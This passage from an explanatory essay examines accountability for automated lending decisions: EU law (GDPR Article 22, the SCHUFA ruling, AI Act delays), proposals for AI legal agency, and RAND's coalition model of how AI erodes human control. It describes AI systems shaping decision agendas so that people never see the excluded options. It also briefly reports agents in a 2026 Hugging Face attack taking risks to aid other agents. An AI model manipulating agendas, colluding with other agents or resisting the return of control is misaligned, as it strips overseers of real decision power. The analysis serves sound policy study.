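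The lender could try to close the gap by having an officer sign every refusal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned against this kind of solution. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

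In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. The person nearest the machine may therefore be partly to blame, but it is a mistake to investigate only that person.

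An officer should answer for a refusal only as far as she had the information, time and authority to change it. Written instructions can hide the lack of these. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. If the lender tells officers to read every bank statement but gives them three minutes per file, they will break the instructions daily, and the lender will be able to blame them. It would be fairer for managers to answer for the values, permissions and workloads they set, and officers for what they could have noticed.

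### Moral and legal agency

Fourie separates moral from legal agency, using Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. A borrower who repays only because he fears the courts has still done everything the law requires. A software system might therefore have legal agency without being a moral agent.

Legal agency also requires more than legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, which even a newborn baby has. Fourie combines the distinction between legal and moral agency with two others, between individuals and collectives and between humans and non-humans, and rates the eight results by how widely people accept them:

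| Possible agent | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional: an adult who signs a contract | Conventional: an adult who keeps or breaks a promise |
| Human collective | Contested: joint authors liable for libel | Contested: a nation blamed for past atrocities |
| Individual non-human | Controversial: an animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial: an AI system held morally responsible |
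| Non-human collective | Conventional: a company that can sue | Contested: a company with moral obligations |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system qualifies as a moral agent, but would consider treating a capable system as a legal agent if it behaves in persistent, hard-to-detect ways that nobody can trace to a particular human decision. Developers, owners and users would remain responsible too. Some people might object that any penalty would fall on the company. Fourie answers that employees remain legal agents when they act in their company roles. But a program, unlike an employee, has no savings or freedom to lose unless the law gives it something of the kind.

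In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. Agents from several companies work on it, and three months later the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

The law would need a way to identify the person behind each AI action, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They think it also needs thick identity, a way to divide AI copies and helpers into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. They compare this to a murder committed by a Wal-Mart employee. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, the employee, who could most easily have prevented the crime, would go unpunished.

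Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Identifiable humans would own it, but AI systems would run it:

1. The owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can grant limited permissions to other agents.
2. The law recognises an action as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate, so each recognised action leads back to the owner.
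3. The A-corp owns the money and computing power that its agents need for their goals. A fine would reduce both, which gives the manager a reason to obey the law and to keep out agents with other aims.
4. A-corps that choose their agents badly lose their resources and fail.

This requires AI systems to have fairly stable goals and to respond to penalties, but not to be conscious. Evidence that they meet the first two conditions is mixed. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents took risks for other agents that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so a fine might not have stopped them. An agent breaking into a network would have no reason to show its certificate, although governments could require one from anyone who buys computing power.

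An A-corp with few assets might be unable to pay the people it harms. Its owners could still be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but someone would have to prove that. Requiring A-corps to carry insurance might help. The legal scholar Jack Balkin rejects the premise and holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. Lynn LoPucki, also a legal scholar, has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues themselves consider the objection that A-corps could lead to an oligarchy of AI systems.

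Thin identity is useful even without the rest of the proposal. The lender should be able to trace every refusal to a version of the software, a set of permissions and the manager who approved them. An A-corp would add little, because the lender is already a company that applicants can sue. The case for an A-corp is stronger when agents from many owners work together and no existing company is clearly in charge.

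### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the article covers the version of the lender's software that grants and refuses loans. A lender might expect the article not to cover the scoring version, because an officer makes the decision.

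The 2023 SCHUFA ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *OQ v Land Hessen*, shows why it may not. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

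The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This gap arose because two companies had divided the stages of one decision between them, and it did not depend on machine learning.

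Under the definition of a decider used so far, SCHUFA's program only predicts, because a probability does not include the cost of a default. The judges used "decision" more broadly, for acts that significantly affect a person. That suits their purpose of settling who owes the applicant an explanation and other safeguards.

It is less clear how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Even officers who refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores may be reading the files and agreeing with the score. The lender could check by showing officers the same file with opposite recommendations, as in the earlier test.

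The lender's earlier plan lets software settle 540 of 600 applications without an officer. Article 22 permits such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An officer could also handle these loans, so it is debatable whether automation is necessary, and the lender might instead ask for consent and send anyone who declines to an officer. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The plan partly meets these conditions because it offers a review to applicants who ask for one.

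The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its rule on human oversight, on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard that output and remain aware of automation bias. These abilities do not guarantee good oversight. Training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from bad advice, and an officer who knows about automation bias may have too many files to counter it.

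The rule does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that, according to the National Law Review, includes credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and that it covers quality management.

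Software that a private lender is using by December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. An old scoring program could therefore remain exempt for years.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The same day, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such statements leave open how to measure whether humans still have control.

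### Counting who can decide

People could lose control without any dramatic event. In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. They argued that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of what these institutions need, they would be under less pressure to serve people, even if everyone kept the right to vote.

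In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, try to make this loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would take away that power. The model tracks the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many humans and AI systems they contain.

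Suppose five managers at the lender set the cost of a default by majority vote. Any three can settle it, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The lender then replaces managers with AI systems, one at a time:

| AI seats | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
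| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems hold two of the five seats, the three remaining managers can still decide everything if they all agree. When AI systems hold three seats, they can decide everything without the managers, who now need the support of at least one AI system to decide anything. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so the shift in control is visible only in who belongs to them.

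Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. In another, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If two managers leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can settle a question. Every coalition still consists only of people, but there are only three minimal ones, each with two members. A lender that tracked only the composition of coalitions would miss this change.

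The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the alternatives that people vote on. Suppose all five seats are human again, and the managers must choose a policy for seasonal workers. An AI assistant prepares the agenda. The managers rank the options as follows:

| Managers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Normal loan | Smaller loan | Refusal |
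| Two | Smaller loan | Refusal | Normal loan |
| One | Refusal | Normal loan | Smaller loan |

In pairwise votes, the normal loan beats the smaller loan by 3 to 2, the smaller loan beats refusal by 4 to 1, and refusal beats the normal loan by 3 to 2. If the managers vote honestly on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins. The assistant can therefore bring about any of the three policies by choosing the order, even though it has no vote and all ten minimal coalitions consist only of humans. It could also make refusal win by leaving the smaller loan off the list.

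In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle pathway, because people never learn about the options AI has excluded. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. *Human empowerment in an AI society* instead defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence, which suggests a more direct test. The managers could write down their own options before seeing the assistant's list, then check whether the result changes when someone shuffles the order.

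### Testing the model

The count of coalitions treats each AI seat as a separate participant. If the two AI seats on the committee run the same model and always vote together, they need only one of the three managers to form a majority. If each manager is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the pair wins 87.5% of the time, compared with about 69% for a member of a committee of five humans who all vote that way. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns more broadly that a few companies and models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make.

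An AI seat might also represent a person. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes AI proxies that would help citizens vote on hundreds of ballot questions. If a proxy follows its owner's views and she can correct it, counting its vote as non-human understates her influence. Conversely, a manager who always follows the software's recommendation counts as human but contributes nothing to the decision. The measure needs evidence about who or what determines each vote, as well as who casts it.

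Moon and Boudreaux describe a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux interprets this as AI systems being in control, but the formal condition alone does not imply that. If five human managers must agree unanimously on everything, the only minimal coalition is all five of them, so the condition is met even though each manager has a veto. The condition is not met when a committee of five AI systems decides everything by majority rule, because any three members form a minimal coalition, which makes ten in total. The end state is therefore a poor warning sign of AI control unless one also looks at who belongs to the coalition.

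Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to reverse the loss: AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly. MIT describes an economic model that supports the worry about skills. In the model, people who get very accurate information from AI have less reason to learn for themselves, and their learning maintains the knowledge everyone shares. Past a tipping point, the loss of shared knowledge can outweigh the benefit of better information. The dosimetrists who grew slower at planning by hand are a small example of lost skill, but nobody has shown that such a tipping point exists for a whole society.

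RAND recommends that organisations test whether they could restore human decisions. The lender's earlier plan would do badly on this test. If the software failed, its four officers, spending ten minutes on each application, could decide only about 192 of the 600 that would arrive in an eight-hour day. The plan may still be sensible, but the lender would need trained staff it could call on, or an agreement to delay loans.

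RAND also recommends tracking changes over many years, because each step may look harmless. If a government handed AI 5% of its remaining human decisions every year, people would make about 60% of its decisions after ten years and about 8% after fifty. These percentages give a decision about parking permits the same weight as one about war, so a record of the changes would also need to measure how important each decision is.

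The same mathematics can help people design control instead of measuring its loss. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome, and judges it by the standards theorists apply to voting rules. One such standard is that everyone's view should count equally. The lender could ask managers, borrowers and debt advisers how bad a default is, then check whether its way of combining the answers gives one group more weight than the lender intended. This would complement the RAND model, which is more useful for finding out who can block or settle a decision.

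### The cost of keeping people in charge

Insisting on a human decider can lead to deaths. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds. If a doctor had to approve each shock first, the patient could die while waiting.

Human deciders can also do harm when they have plenty of time. Suppose a hospital examines 100,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 show a cancer. A program working alone misses 5% of the cancers, and radiologists who make the final decision with its advice miss 8%. If the program raises no more false alarms than they do, requiring a radiologist to decide leads to 30 more missed cancers a year. Knowing that a human missed the cancer does little for those patients. Experiments on people who decide with AI make such a result plausible where the AI is better at the task.

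A machine's greater accuracy is no reason to let it choose the aim. Cardiologists decide in advance which heart rhythms should trigger a shock, and hospitals have to weigh missed cancers against needless biopsies.

People can also keep the ability to take decisions back from AI without doing much harm. If radiologists stayed in practice by deciding only a tenth of the scans, chosen at random, the expected number of cancers missed as a result would fall from 30 to three. The program could check those scans afterwards and flag any where its result differed for a second look, which might prevent some of those three misses.

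Legitimacy is harder to weigh against accuracy. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, on American democracy, holds that decisions involving AI must stay under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest them. That does not require a person to approve every case. A lender could let software settle most applications and still meet the standard by naming the managers responsible, giving understandable reasons and offering a real appeal.

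Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. The staff time such a rule requires depends largely on how many decisions it covers. Assigning an officer to every application would take the lender 100 staff hours a day. If five managers instead met for three hours every quarter to set the cost of a default and decide what the software may do, they would spend a total of 60 hours a year, and their decisions would affect every applicant.
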